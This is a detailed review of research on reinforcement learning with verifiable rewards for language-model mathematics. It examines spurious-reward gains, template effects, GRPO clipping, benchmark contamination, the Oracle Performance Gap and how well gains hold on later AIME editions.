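Part of the puzzle comes from the starting score. A chat template wraps a question in markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Models trained for conversation have seen these markers many times. According to Wu and colleagues, base models like Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which have had only pretraining, have not. The team tested several models on MATH-500 with and without their official template:

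| Model | With template | Without template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.6% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 82.2% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 38.8% | 43.6% |

Removing the template raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.6 points, almost exactly the gain from training with random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues used the official system prompt and started from 49.4%. Their model reached about 70.8% with random rewards and 78.5% with correct ones. Compared with the 72.2% the model scores without the template, random rewards gave no improvement and correct rewards added about 6 points. This comparison is approximate because the two teams used different evaluation programs. Chandak and colleagues included *Spurious Rewards* among the seven papers whose starting scores they compared with higher published ones.

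The template also explains why the conversation-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B hardly gained from spurious rewards in Wu and colleagues' replication. That version had already learned to work with the template, so it had no such loss to recover.

If reinforcement learning raises a model's score by teaching it to cope with the prompt template, the gain will carry over to a newer version of the benchmark, because the evaluator will put the new problems in the same template. Testing on new problems therefore rules out memorised answers as the source of a gain, but not adaptation to the template.

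Wu and colleagues interpret the recovery of the no-template score as "memory recall", but the scores alone do not support that, because a model that solves problems by calculation would also do better once it could handle the template. The prefix test links the score to memory. It shows that memory was available to the model, but it does not show how often the model used it.

### Could the clipping rule turn noise into a signal?

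Even a model that only needs to recall answers, or get used to a template, needs something to push it in that direction. Wu and colleagues, building on a derivation by Shao and colleagues, suggest that the push comes from clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. The rule looks at the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

of the token's new probability to its old one. With the usual setting of 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. Once the ratio is above 1.2, positive advantages stop pushing the probability up, but negative ones can still push it down. Once it is below 0.8, negative advantages stop pushing it down, but positive ones can still push it up. Between the limits, random pushes in both directions cancel on average.

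A token that starts at a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. Clipping nudges it back when it crosses either one, so random rewards leave it roughly where it was. A token that starts at 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. Because no probability can exceed 1, clipping can only correct this token upward. The same is true of any token that starts above $1/1.2$, or about 0.83. Over many updates, tokens that were already very likely should become even likelier.

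To connect this with memory, the team looked at the probabilities the model gave to number tokens in the final answers to 100 problems from each benchmark. On MATH-500, these were consistently high before and after training. On 10-step RandomCalculation, they were more spread out, and a typical value was 0.5. The clipping bias would therefore favour the MATH-500 answers but not the RandomCalculation ones.

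The argument predicts the right pattern, but it does not require memorisation. The last number in a worked solution is also highly predictable when the model has just calculated it correctly. Clipping would favour any strong tendency, good or bad, which may be why Llama did not benefit.

Making likely tokens more likely also doesn't explain a gain of 20 points. If training only strengthened the tokens that were already most likely, the model's score would approach the one it gets by always choosing the most likely token. With the template, that score was 50.6%, barely above the 48.8% it averaged over 16 random samples. The gain therefore requires a change in which tokens are most likely. Wu and colleagues say that the model recalls the answers after learning the answer format, but they also say that this format had a low probability at the start, and the clipping argument doesn't explain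 why it would become likely.

Experiments that switch clipping off have produced conflicting results. In their main comparison, Shao and colleagues found a gain of about 21 points with clipping and no robust gain without it, although scores in some of their other runs without clipping rose or fell by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the training several times and found nearly the reverse. Runs without clipping often improved, and runs with it could get worse. They also found that clipping in Qwen2.5-Math-7B affected about 0.1% of tokens on average, or four tokens in a response of 4,096, and never more than 0.2%.

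Chen and colleagues calculate that, with their settings, the ordinary training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that clipping cannot be causing the gains. Their experiments support this conclusion better than the calculation does. With random rewards, the ordinary signal points in a different direction at each step and largely cancels out, so the much smaller correction from clipping could still matter after hundreds of steps if it always pointed the same way.

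Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared training algorithms under random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, two methods that follow the theoretically correct update more closely. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another, so a single run that improves under random rewards may have done so by chance. The researchers also tested a simple choice between two options that were equally good on average, and GRPO drifted towards the one it was more likely to choose at the start. This bias towards initially likely choices appears in a small problem, but its size in a language model is uncertain.

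### Habits instead of answers

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains more to the model's existing habits than to memorised answers. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It was right in 60.9% of the solutions with code and 28.0% of those without. During training with random rewards, the share with code eventually reached 95.6%.

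Those numbers allow a rough check. If the two accuracies stayed the same and only the share of code changed, the overall score would rise from about 49% to

$$0.956 \times 60.9\% + 0.044 \times 28.0\% \approx 59.5\%$$

which is a gain of 10 points, about half of what random rewards achieved. This assumes that code helps as much on the problems where the model previously avoided it. In Shao and colleagues' own breakdown, averaged over different rewards, problems on which the model switched from words to code account for 58.3% of the gain.

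The researchers also made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. This is good evidence that writing code helps the Qwen model, and that how much it helps depends on what a model learned earlier.

Code is only part of the explanation, however. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only answers without Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the wrong-answer reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500. They suggest that the model may also have improved in other ways, such as repeating itself less, and they present code as a case study rather than a complete account.

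Memory and habit are hard to separate. The model kept its accuracy when the researchers changed the numbers in common benchmark problems, so it wasn't only reciting answers. But when they put the same problems into a different story, it stopped using code, which looks like familiarity with a kind of problem and its usual wording. Wu and colleagues think the training data may have contained benchmark problems with detailed solutions. Some of those solutions could have been in Python, and if so, the model could be using a helpful habit and following a remembered solution in the same answer.

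In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues give clipping a more central role and state that large gains from random rewards on Qwen need not reflect "genuine capability improvements". Neither they nor Wu and colleagues believe that random rewards teach new mathematics, so the two teams now disagree mainly about what the training brings out in the model.

### Looking for the memory inside the model

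Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, tried to find the recalled answers in the model's internal activity. They began with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to token $t$ of a text with $T$ tokens. As training on wrong answers went on, the correct MATH-500 answers became less surprising to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the full text of problem and answer became more surprising. For Llama, both became more surprising. This fits a model that is learning to go straight to stored answers, though a model that had merely become better at solving the problems would also find the answers less surprising.

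The team then located the effect in the model's layers, the stages through which it processes a text. They treated problems as leaked if the starting model had failed them and the trained model solved them. The trained model scored 98% on a sample of these problems from MATH-500. Putting the starting model's weights back into part of layers 18 to 20 reduced this to 86%. On Minerva Math, the same change reduced the score from 88% to 72%. Scores barely changed on problems that the model had handled consistently all along, or on LiveMathBench, which the team used as its clean comparison.

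The label "leaked" is open to doubt, because a problem that changes from wrong to right may be one the model remembers or one where training fixed the format. In Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of Minerva Math's 272 problems from 60% of the text, so there is hardly any sign that it had memorised the benchmark. Yet the intervention had a larger effect on Minerva Math than on MATH-500, so the layers may do something more general than retrieve memorised answers.

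Yan and colleagues also built a more selective test. A detector scores each problem for signs of leakage, and the program weakens 50 selected neurons in layer 19 only if the score is high. The detector flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 problems that had gone from wrong to right, and the model then failed 19 of the 128. The detector flagged none of the 30 AIME 2025 problems or the 100 LiveMathBench problems.

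The more convincing half of this result is that the detector reacts to old problems and not to new ones. The 19 lost problems are only 15% of those gained, so this method directly ties only a small part of the gain to the suspected shortcut. The reported significance ($p \approx 0.000004$, from McNemar's test) is also misleading, because the team chose only problems that the trained model had solved, so any disturbance could lower the score but not raise it. Weakening 50 random neurons on the same problems would show how much of the loss comes from disturbance alone.

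### From Qwen to other models

The prefix test makes it very likely that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen much of MATH-500. Wu and colleagues found similar signs in the base versions of Qwen3, and Yan and colleagues found a weaker version of the same internal pattern in a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model. They describe this as "within-family" evidence and do not claim that it holds for every model. The Llama and OLMo 2 models in these studies showed little sign of memorising the tests, but that doesn't prove that memorisation is the only way a model can gain from random rewards.

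Chen and colleagues argue that contamination does not explain the gains from random rewards. They found such gains in QwQ-32B, a larger Qwen model, and in a version of Llama 8B trained on answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. In an unclipped run, that Llama model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score dropped sharply. This rebuttal is incomplete because Chen and colleagues also report signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1. Their more useful finding is that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, gained much less, so contamination alone does not guarantee a large gain.

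Their own explanation is that stronger models suffer less from random rewards. With 16 attempts at a problem, $n$ of them correct, they calculate the expected loss of useful signal as

$$\frac{n(16-n)}{16}$$

The loss is 4 when half the attempts are correct and 3 when either twelve or four are, so on this measure a weak model should be no worse off than a strong one. In every case the loss equals the entire useful signal, because random rewards give correct answers no advantage on average. The formula may help explain why some training runs are steadier than others, but not why accuracy would go up. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) takes a related view, attributing the conflicting results to how well a model already fits the task.

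*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence that contamination is not the whole explanation. The study used freshly generated arithmetic word problems to train copies of OLMo 2 7B saved at different points in its development. A copy from the end of general pretraining initially solved 2.5% of the test problems. Correct rewards added 79.5 percentage points on average, and random rewards only 4.3. Developers often follow general pretraining with mid-training, a phase that uses selected, more task-focused text. A copy from 5 billion tokens into mid-training initially solved 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

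A leaked test cannot explain the difference between the copies, because the problems were new. The answers that happened to be rewarded don't explain it either. In a separate experiment, both copies trained on exactly the same responses with the same random rewards, and the later copy still gained more. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In the best of 32 runs, which used a later copy, the score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, the score never went above 23%.

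The effect of random rewards varied widely. Four of the eight runs produced most of the 26.8-point average gain. Across twelve mid-training copies, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points. Mao and colleagues accept that the model may only have learned a better way of producing answers it could already work out. Mid-training may also have made it familiar with this type of problem, which would be a milder form of the same difficulty even if no test items leaked.

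In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment with planted test items, the best causal evidence on contamination, the extra gain was only a little over two points, so Qwen's 21.4-point gain should not be taken as typical of contamination. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of flawed rewards in RLVR, describes the cause of the spurious-reward gains as an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

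### Random rewards as a control

Shao and colleagues recommend comparing new training methods with random and format-only rewards, and testing them on several model families. This comparison is useful even when a newer benchmark version rules out memorisation, because the gain may still not come from the new method. Suppose a trained model gains 12 points on the new version, and the same starting model gains 9 after equally long training with random rewards. Most of the 12 points then probably come from format or existing habits.

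The comparison needs several runs of each kind, because random rewards can raise the score in one run and lower it in the next. Subtracting 9 from 12 doesn't measure exactly what the correct rewards taught, because the two kinds of training can improve a model in different ways. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B at first wrote more code and later less, as its solutions in words improved. If a random-reward run gains nothing, though, it is much more likely that the correct rewards caused the gain in the runs that used them.

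## Why can training on the training split score as well as training on the test split?

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model gains from training on the test problems themselves. It used two conversation-trained Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. It trained one copy of each model with GRPO on a benchmark's training split and another copy, the "oracle", on the test split. The two copies scored almost the same on the test split, even though the oracle had trained on those very problems.

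### The Oracle Performance Gap

The team's measure is the Oracle Performance Gap (OPG), the relative shortfall of the model trained on the training split:

$$\mathrm{OPG} = \frac{T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}}}{T_{\text{test}}}$$

Here $T_{\text{test}}$ is the oracle's score on the test split and $T_{\text{train}}$ is the other copy's score on the same split. On MATH, the 7B oracle scored 74.00% and the copy trained on the training split 74.04%, so the OPG is (74.00 − 74.04) / 74.00, or about −0.05%. Each score is an average over ten evaluation runs. The third benchmark in this table, DeepScaler, is the team's own collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems:

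| Benchmark and model | No extra training | 10% of training split | Whole training split | Test split | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 3B | 62.20% | 63.88% | 64.62% | 64.62% | 0.00% |
| MATH, 7B | 68.80% | 73.64% | 74.04% | 74.00% | −0.05% |
| GSM8K, 3B | 83.02% | 82.95% | 87.04% | 87.98% | 1.07% |
| GSM8K, 7B | 88.40% | 88.76% | 91.72% | 91.87% | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler, 3B | 33.38% | 34.12% | 35.22% | 34.95% | −0.77% |
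| DeepScaler, 7B | 35.70% | 42.05% | 42.36% | 42.64% | 0.66% |

On the fourth benchmark, HeadQA, a set of Spanish medical exam questions, the OPG was about 0.5% for both models. The paper's starting scores for HeadQA match, to two decimals, its scores for models fine-tuned on the test split. One of the two pairs is probably a copying error, so the size of the gains is uncertain. The OPG is unaffected because it does not use the starting score.

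The ten runs average out randomness in sampling answers but not in training, because they all test the same trained model. Small differences between OPGs therefore mean little. An earlier version of the paper, from 2025, reported an OPG of −5.07% for the 7B model on DeepScaler and gave no confidence intervals.

### What the percentage leaves out

The OPG formula leaves out the starting score, so two copies of a model that training had not changed would have an OPG of zero. Comparing gains is more informative. On GSM8K, the test split added 4.96 points to the 3B model and the training split added 4.02. The OPG of 1.07% looks negligible, but the training split's gain was a fifth smaller than the oracle's. On MATH, the two splits added the same amount. On DeepScaler, the 3B model gained less than two points from either split, which leaves very little to compare.

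The paper's additional checks have the same problem. The OPG was between 0.16% and 1.10% for Llama 3 8B and for three sets of questions outside mathematics, but the paper gives no starting scores for these, so it is unclear how much training raised the scores.

The splits also differ in size. GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, which is between 10% and 20% of its training split. The 7B model scored 88.76% after training on 10% of the training split and 89.58% after training on 20%, while the oracle scored 91.87%. The 3B model scored 82.95%, 83.93% and 87.98% respectively. With a similar number of problems, then, training on the test split scored about 2 to 5 points higher. Chen and colleagues write that the OPG stayed low for training subsets of every size. This is true of MATH, where 10% of the data gave the 7B model nearly its whole gain, but on GSM8K the gap closed only because the training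 split is much larger.

### The comparison with supervised fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues contrast these results with supervised fine-tuning, where the OPG on MATH was 22% for the 3B model and 35% for the 7B model. Both figures are for a version of the training split that includes worked reasoning from a teacher model. The 7B model scored 42.0% after fine-tuning on that version and 64.2% after fine-tuning on the test split. When the training split included only answers, it scored 23.6%, which would make the OPG 63%.

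However, the 7B model scored 68.8% with no extra training, so fine-tuning made it worse even when it trained on the test split. Nearly all the fine-tuned scores in the paper are below the starting score. The large OPG is therefore mostly the difference between two drops in score, and the model trained on the larger split went through more updates that could make it worse. On GSM8K, five passes in batches of 512 come to roughly 75 updates on the training split and 15 on the test split.

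*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) offers a better comparison, because its fine-tuning improved the models. The team added half of the questions from each of six benchmarks to the training data. Adding them during fine-tuning, with worked answers from a stronger model, raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 38.4% to 47.2%. When the team added them during reinforcement learning instead, the model scored 39.7%, compared with 40.5% after training on clean data. A Llama model scored 37.6% with the test questions and 35.4% without them, a difference the team does not consider significant. The reinforcement learning was short, and only half of each benchmark was in the training data, so these averages may understate the effect on the questions used in training. Still, the experiment supports the main finding of Chen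 and colleagues that a brief round of GRPO on test questions improves scores little more than GRPO on other questions.

### Stress tests by difficulty, distance and wording

If training on the test split gives no advantage over training on the training split, a good score on unseen test problems could mean either that the model has learned something general or that the problems are too similar to the training data to tell. Chen and colleagues ran three further experiments to find out which.

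In the first experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted MATH problems into five levels of difficulty, and the team trained a separate copy of each model on each level. The five 7B copies had almost the same average score over all levels, from 78.6% to 80.1%. On the hardest level, though, the copy trained on those problems solved 64.0% of them, 9.1 points more than the average of the other four. On the easiest level, the lead was only 2.6 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that averaging had hidden the gap.

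The comparison mixes two advantages, because the other copies had practised neither these problems nor any others of the same difficulty. Scores on hard problems that none of the copies had practised help to separate the two:

| Hardest level | Starting model | Trained on the hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, practised problems | 52.0% | 64.0% |
| 7B, unseen problems | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| 3B, practised problems | 43.5% | 46.5% |
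| 3B, unseen problems | 22.5% | 47.5% |

The 7B model appears to have learned the individual problems, while the 3B model improved far more on problems it had not seen. Scores on the unseen problems all move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests 40 problems per level, so the 7B model's improvement there would be one problem. The team also chose the checkpoints for the unseen problems by their scores on those same problems. We therefore can't tell from the table whether models trained with GRPO learn individual problems.

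The paper also reports that training on hard problems helps on easy ones but not the other way round. Much of this asymmetry existed before training. The 7B copy trained on the hardest level solved 94.5% of the easiest problems, one percentage point less than the starting model. The copy trained on the easiest level solved 52.0% of the hardest problems, the same as the starting model.

For the second experiment, the team represented 44,785 mathematics problems as embeddings, trained on 2,000 that lay close together, and tested on five groups of 80 problems at increasing distances. The table gives the change from the starting model in percentage points:

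| Model | Nearest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

Chen and colleagues call this a "performance inversion", because training on a narrow set of problems eventually does harm. Each group has 80 problems, so the losses in the last column amount to two or three problems and could easily be chance. The steady decline in both models is more convincing, though both took the same test. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the 2025 version of the paper reported a gain of 17.5 points on the nearest group.

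In the third experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote MATH problems so that each stated a false rule, and an answer counted as correct only if it followed that rule. One problem puts addition and subtraction before multiplication and division, and asks for the value of $(3x-2)/(x-2)$ at $x=0$. Under the new rule the numerator is $3 \times (0-2) = -6$ and the answer is 3, but the model used the normal order and answered 1. The 7B model trained on MATH scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the rewritten ones. The 3B model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

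Faulty questions explain only a little of this drop, since reviewers judged about 95% of a sample of 50 solvable. But the paper gives no score for the untrained models on the rewritten problems. They may have failed to apply the false rules just as often, in which case the result comes from a weakness in Qwen2.5, not from reinforcement learning.

### Three explanations for the missing gap

Chen and colleagues favour the explanation that the two splits are redundant. Benchmark makers usually draw both from the same source, so most test problems closely resemble problems in the training split, and a model that has learned those training problems gains nothing more from the test problems. The decline with distance fits this explanation, as does the shallow generalisation that Spiesberger and colleagues found when they fine-tuned on half of a benchmark. The GSM8K results fit it less well, because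 a training subset about as large as the test split was clearly less useful than the test split.

Another explanation is that reinforcement learning extracts little information from any single problem. The model's only feedback on an attempt is a score, and Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, calculate the most that $k$ pass-or-fail scores can convey. If the model passes with probability $p$, the limit in bits is

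$$k\,H(p) = -k\left[\,p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\,\right]$$

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* gives the example of a training run with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, which provides at most 320,000 bits. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the oracle made five attempts at each problem per pass, for at most five passes. That provides at most 25 bits for a problem it solves half the time, and at most about 7 bits for one it solves one time in twenty. A whole number below 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the limit alone does not prevent a model from learning short answers.

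A bigger obstacle is that the model is scored only on answers it has already tried. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) showed this in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* by planting secrets, such as a two-digit code for a made-up user, in the training data of a small Qwen model. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes, and GRPO stored none. Even when a code appeared 64 times in the data, the model guessed it correctly at most ten times in 1,536 attempts.

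GRPO did store some information about three-digit additions, most of which the model could already do. After allowing for what the model learned about addition in general, Tan and colleagues measured about 57 bits of information specific to the 2,000 training examples, compared with 193 bits for supervised fine-tuning at the same accuracy. GRPO thus seems to memorise best the answers that a model already gives often, which add little to its score. *Too Correct to Learn* (2026) attributes the poor results of ordinary GRPO on MATH to problems that recent models always solve, which provide no training signal. An oracle that starts at 69% may therefore learn little from most of the test problems.

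The remaining explanation is that reinforcement learning mainly brings out ability the model already has, so it matters little which problems it is trained on. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem each. Training on one of these problems raised the MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on 1,209 problems. Much of the gain from single-problem training comes from correcting the answer format, and the team found the same for training on the full set.

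Morris and colleagues limited the size of the update instead of the number of problems. They trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes) and raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 64.6% to 74.6% on MATH-500. Training all 7.6 billion parameters gave 78.2%. The 26 bytes hold 208 bits, less than half a bit for each of the 500 test problems, so the update could not have contained their answers. It could still have made the model more likely to recall answers from pretraining, and Morris and colleagues note that earlier exposure may be why Qwen needs such small updates.

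### How to tell the explanations apart

More than one of these explanations may be right, and their importance probably differs between benchmarks. Redundancy is the easiest to test. An evaluator could group the test problems by whether the training split contains closely similar ones, then calculate the OPG for each group. If redundancy is the cause, the gap should reappear among the problems without close matches. The distance experiment was close to this test, but it had no oracle trained on the distant problems.

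To test whether the signal is too weak, researchers could train the oracle for much longer and with more attempts per problem. A result from Wang, Yang and colleagues, who trained a model on another single problem, about wind pressure on a sail, suggests that this would make a difference. The problem's answer key was 12.8, although the correct value is closer to 12.7, and before training the model answered 12.8 in only 6.3% of attempts. Within 100 steps of 1,024 attempts each, the model's accuracy against that key approached 100%. GRPO can therefore teach a model one particular answer, even a slightly wrong one, if the model gets tens of thousands of attempts instead of 25. Researchers could measure how much of this happens in ordinary training by giving some test problems deliberately wrong keys, because a model that had only become better at mathematics would not give the wrong answers.

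Testing whether the 7B model already had the ability needs either training that cannot teach the subject, such as training with random rewards, or a better prompt with no training. If either one produces the same five-point gain on MATH, the choice of split didn't matter. It would also help to sample the starting model many times on the problems that only the trained model solves. If the starting model occasionally gets each of them right, training has probably made it more reliable without teaching it anything new.

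### Later versions and contamination

The OPG uses no scores from other versions of the benchmark, and the same OPG can occur with very different results on a later version. It will be near zero if training on either split teaches the model the answer format, and also if it teaches a trick for a few common types of problem. On a version where those types are rare, only the gain from learning the format would remain. In the distance experiment, a single round of training raised scores by as much as 7.25 points or lowered them by as much as 2.5, depending on how far the test problems were from the training data.

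A near-zero OPG also does not mean that contamination is harmless, because it covers only test problems that the model attempts a small number of times during reinforcement learning, without worked solutions. The 8.8 points that Wang, Li and colleagues measured came from adding the same kind of questions one training stage earlier, with solutions.

The OPG cannot detect leaks in pretraining, because both copies inherit them from the same starting model. Chen and colleagues argue that a leak cannot explain their result, since both copies clearly outperform the starting model. But training can lead a model to use leaked material that it did not use before. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) trained models on facts that contained no personal information. Afterwards, they could extract 37.0% of the memorised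 e-mail addresses from DeepSeek-V3.1, up from 15.5%.

After clean GRPO, the contaminated models in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment with planted test items also led on HumanEval and GSMPlus, which had not been planted, though by a smaller margin than on the planted benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, they led only on the planted benchmarks. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this difference as a sign that GRPO turns leaked data into more general skill. GSMPlus is weak evidence for this because its problems are edited versions of the leaked GSM8K problems, but HumanEval has no such connection to the planted Python tasks. A leak can therefore account for part of the gain on a related benchmark, which makes that benchmark a less reliable control after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning.

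## Do gains in mathematics and contest programming hold on later editions?

Yearly contests come close to a natural experiment. AIME takes place every February, so a model whose training data ended in January 2025 may have memorised AIME 2024 but cannot have memorised AIME 2025. LiveCodeBench allows a similar comparison for contest programming because its problems have release dates.

Several teams have published scores on two or more editions of a benchmark for models before and after reinforcement learning. Most of the larger gains hold at least partly on later editions, but how much varies a good deal between models, and some of that variation has little to do with mathematics.

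### How new is a new exam?

Exams vary in difficulty from year to year, so *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) used the scores of human contestants to adjust for this. A model that matches the top 10% of students in one year should roughly match the top 10% in another, even if the score required is different. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than their 2025 results predicted by this rule, and QwQ-Preview-32B, an early reasoning model, scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent university-run contest, which suggests that AIME 2024 had leaked into training data.

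The method assumes that problems hard for students are also hard for models. It also covers only finished models, so it cannot show whether the excess came from pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

New problems can also resemble old ones. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found similar versions of 8 problems from AIME 2025 and one from HMMT 2025. They think the effect on scores is small because most of these problems were easy. The same argument is reasonable for training gains, since a model that already solves an easy problem cannot gain much on it. Still, the eight AIME problems could account for up to 27 percentage points, and many of the gains discussed below are under 10.

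A new exam can also soon overlap with public training data. In *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a team at Amazon screened nine million public fine-tuning examples for leaked test problems by searching for shared phrases. The team found 25 matches with AIME 2024 and one with AIME 2026, although the 2026 exam was about seven months old when the report appeared.

Each exam also has only 30 problems, worth 3.3 points each. *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a standard error on AIME 2024 of 1.8 points with 16 attempts per problem and 0.7 with 64, but neither figure includes the variation that comes from the choice of problems. If the improvement varies from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between the gains on two exams has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points, however many attempts the model makes.

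### Seventeen models retested

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested 17 models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning, together with their starting models. They ran each model ten times on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, using the same evaluation program for all models and sampling settings tuned for each one.

This much care was justified because, in preliminary tests, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices during sampling) moved a model's AIME 2024 score by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature also moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, a setting that excludes unlikely words, moved them by up to 8.

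The table gives the gains for ten of the models. The R1-Distill models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on answers from DeepSeek-R1.

| Trained model | Starting model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +7.6 | +4.7 |
| STILL-3 | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +6.0 | +1.7 |
| II-Thought | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +3.3 | +1.7 |
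| Open-RS3 | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +1.0 | +2.4 |
| Light-R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +0.7 | +2.0 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-7B | +10.7 | +4.3 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | +16.4 | +15.7 |

Averaged over the 17 models, the gain was 4.5 points on AIME 2024 and 2.4 on AIME 2025, so it was disappointing even on the older exam. Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but the retest found no significant improvement on either exam. The two L1 models scored no better than their starting model, but their developers had trained them mainly to give shorter answers.

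DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero kept almost their whole gain on the newer exam. The DeepScaleR result is less certain, because a second analysis in the same paper gives its gains as 9.0 points on AIME 2024 and 4.4 on AIME 2025. When that analysis counted the problems a model solved at least once in ten attempts, DeepScaleR led its starting model by only 0.2 points on AIME 2024 and 2.2 on AIME 2025. Training had therefore mostly made it more reliable on problems the starting model could already solve in some attempts.

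Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is very susceptible to overfitting, citing the drop in the trained models' scores from AIME 2024 to AIME 2025. The drop alone is weak evidence, because the starting models' scores fell too. DeepScaleR scored 6.7 points lower on the 2025 exam, and its starting model scored 6.4 points lower.

The gains of LIMR and Oat-Zero are better evidence for their conclusion. Both models started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could complete the text of many AIME 2024 problems but far fewer from AIME 2025. Random rewards had also raised that base model's AIME 2024 score about as much as LIMR's training did. The two models' gains on AIME 2024 may well come from memorization, format or behavior the base model already had.

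The paper contrasts this with supervised fine-tuning, whose gains carried over better. OpenThinker, for example, beat its comparison model by 18.2 points on AIME 2024 and 18.7 on AIME 2025. However, the paper lists Eurus-2 PRIME among the fine-tuned models, although it had also gone through reinforcement learning. Its lead was 5.5 points on AIME 2024 and 6.7 on AIME 2025. Part of that lead came from earlier fine-tuning, but the case still makes the contrast less clear.

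### Gains on three AIME editions

When a model gains less on the second of two exams, the cause could be leaked problems in the first or the particular problems in the second. A third exam helps distinguish between these explanations. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026), which introduces a training method called ConSPO, gives scores on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026 for four starting models. The table below shows the gains from ordinary GRPO in that paper, along with gains reported in *AceReason-Nemotron*, *Rufus-Air* and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a study of how training changes a model's answers.

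| Study | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConSPO paper | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +7.7 | +2.2 | +6.5 |
| ConSPO paper | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +8.1 | +5.6 | +8.4 |
| ConSPO paper | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | +13.9 | +4.2 | +13.6 |
| ConSPO paper | Qwen3-4B-Base | +7.3 | +5.0 | +5.7 |
| *AceReason-Nemotron* | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +13.5 | +14.6 | – |
| *AceReason-Nemotron* | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +8.9 | +17.2 | – |
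| *What RL Brings to Reasoning* | Qwen3-4B | +10.6 | +13.1 | – |
| *Rufus-Air*, reasoning stage | GLM-4.5-Air-Base after fine-tuning | – | −2.8 | −2.6 |

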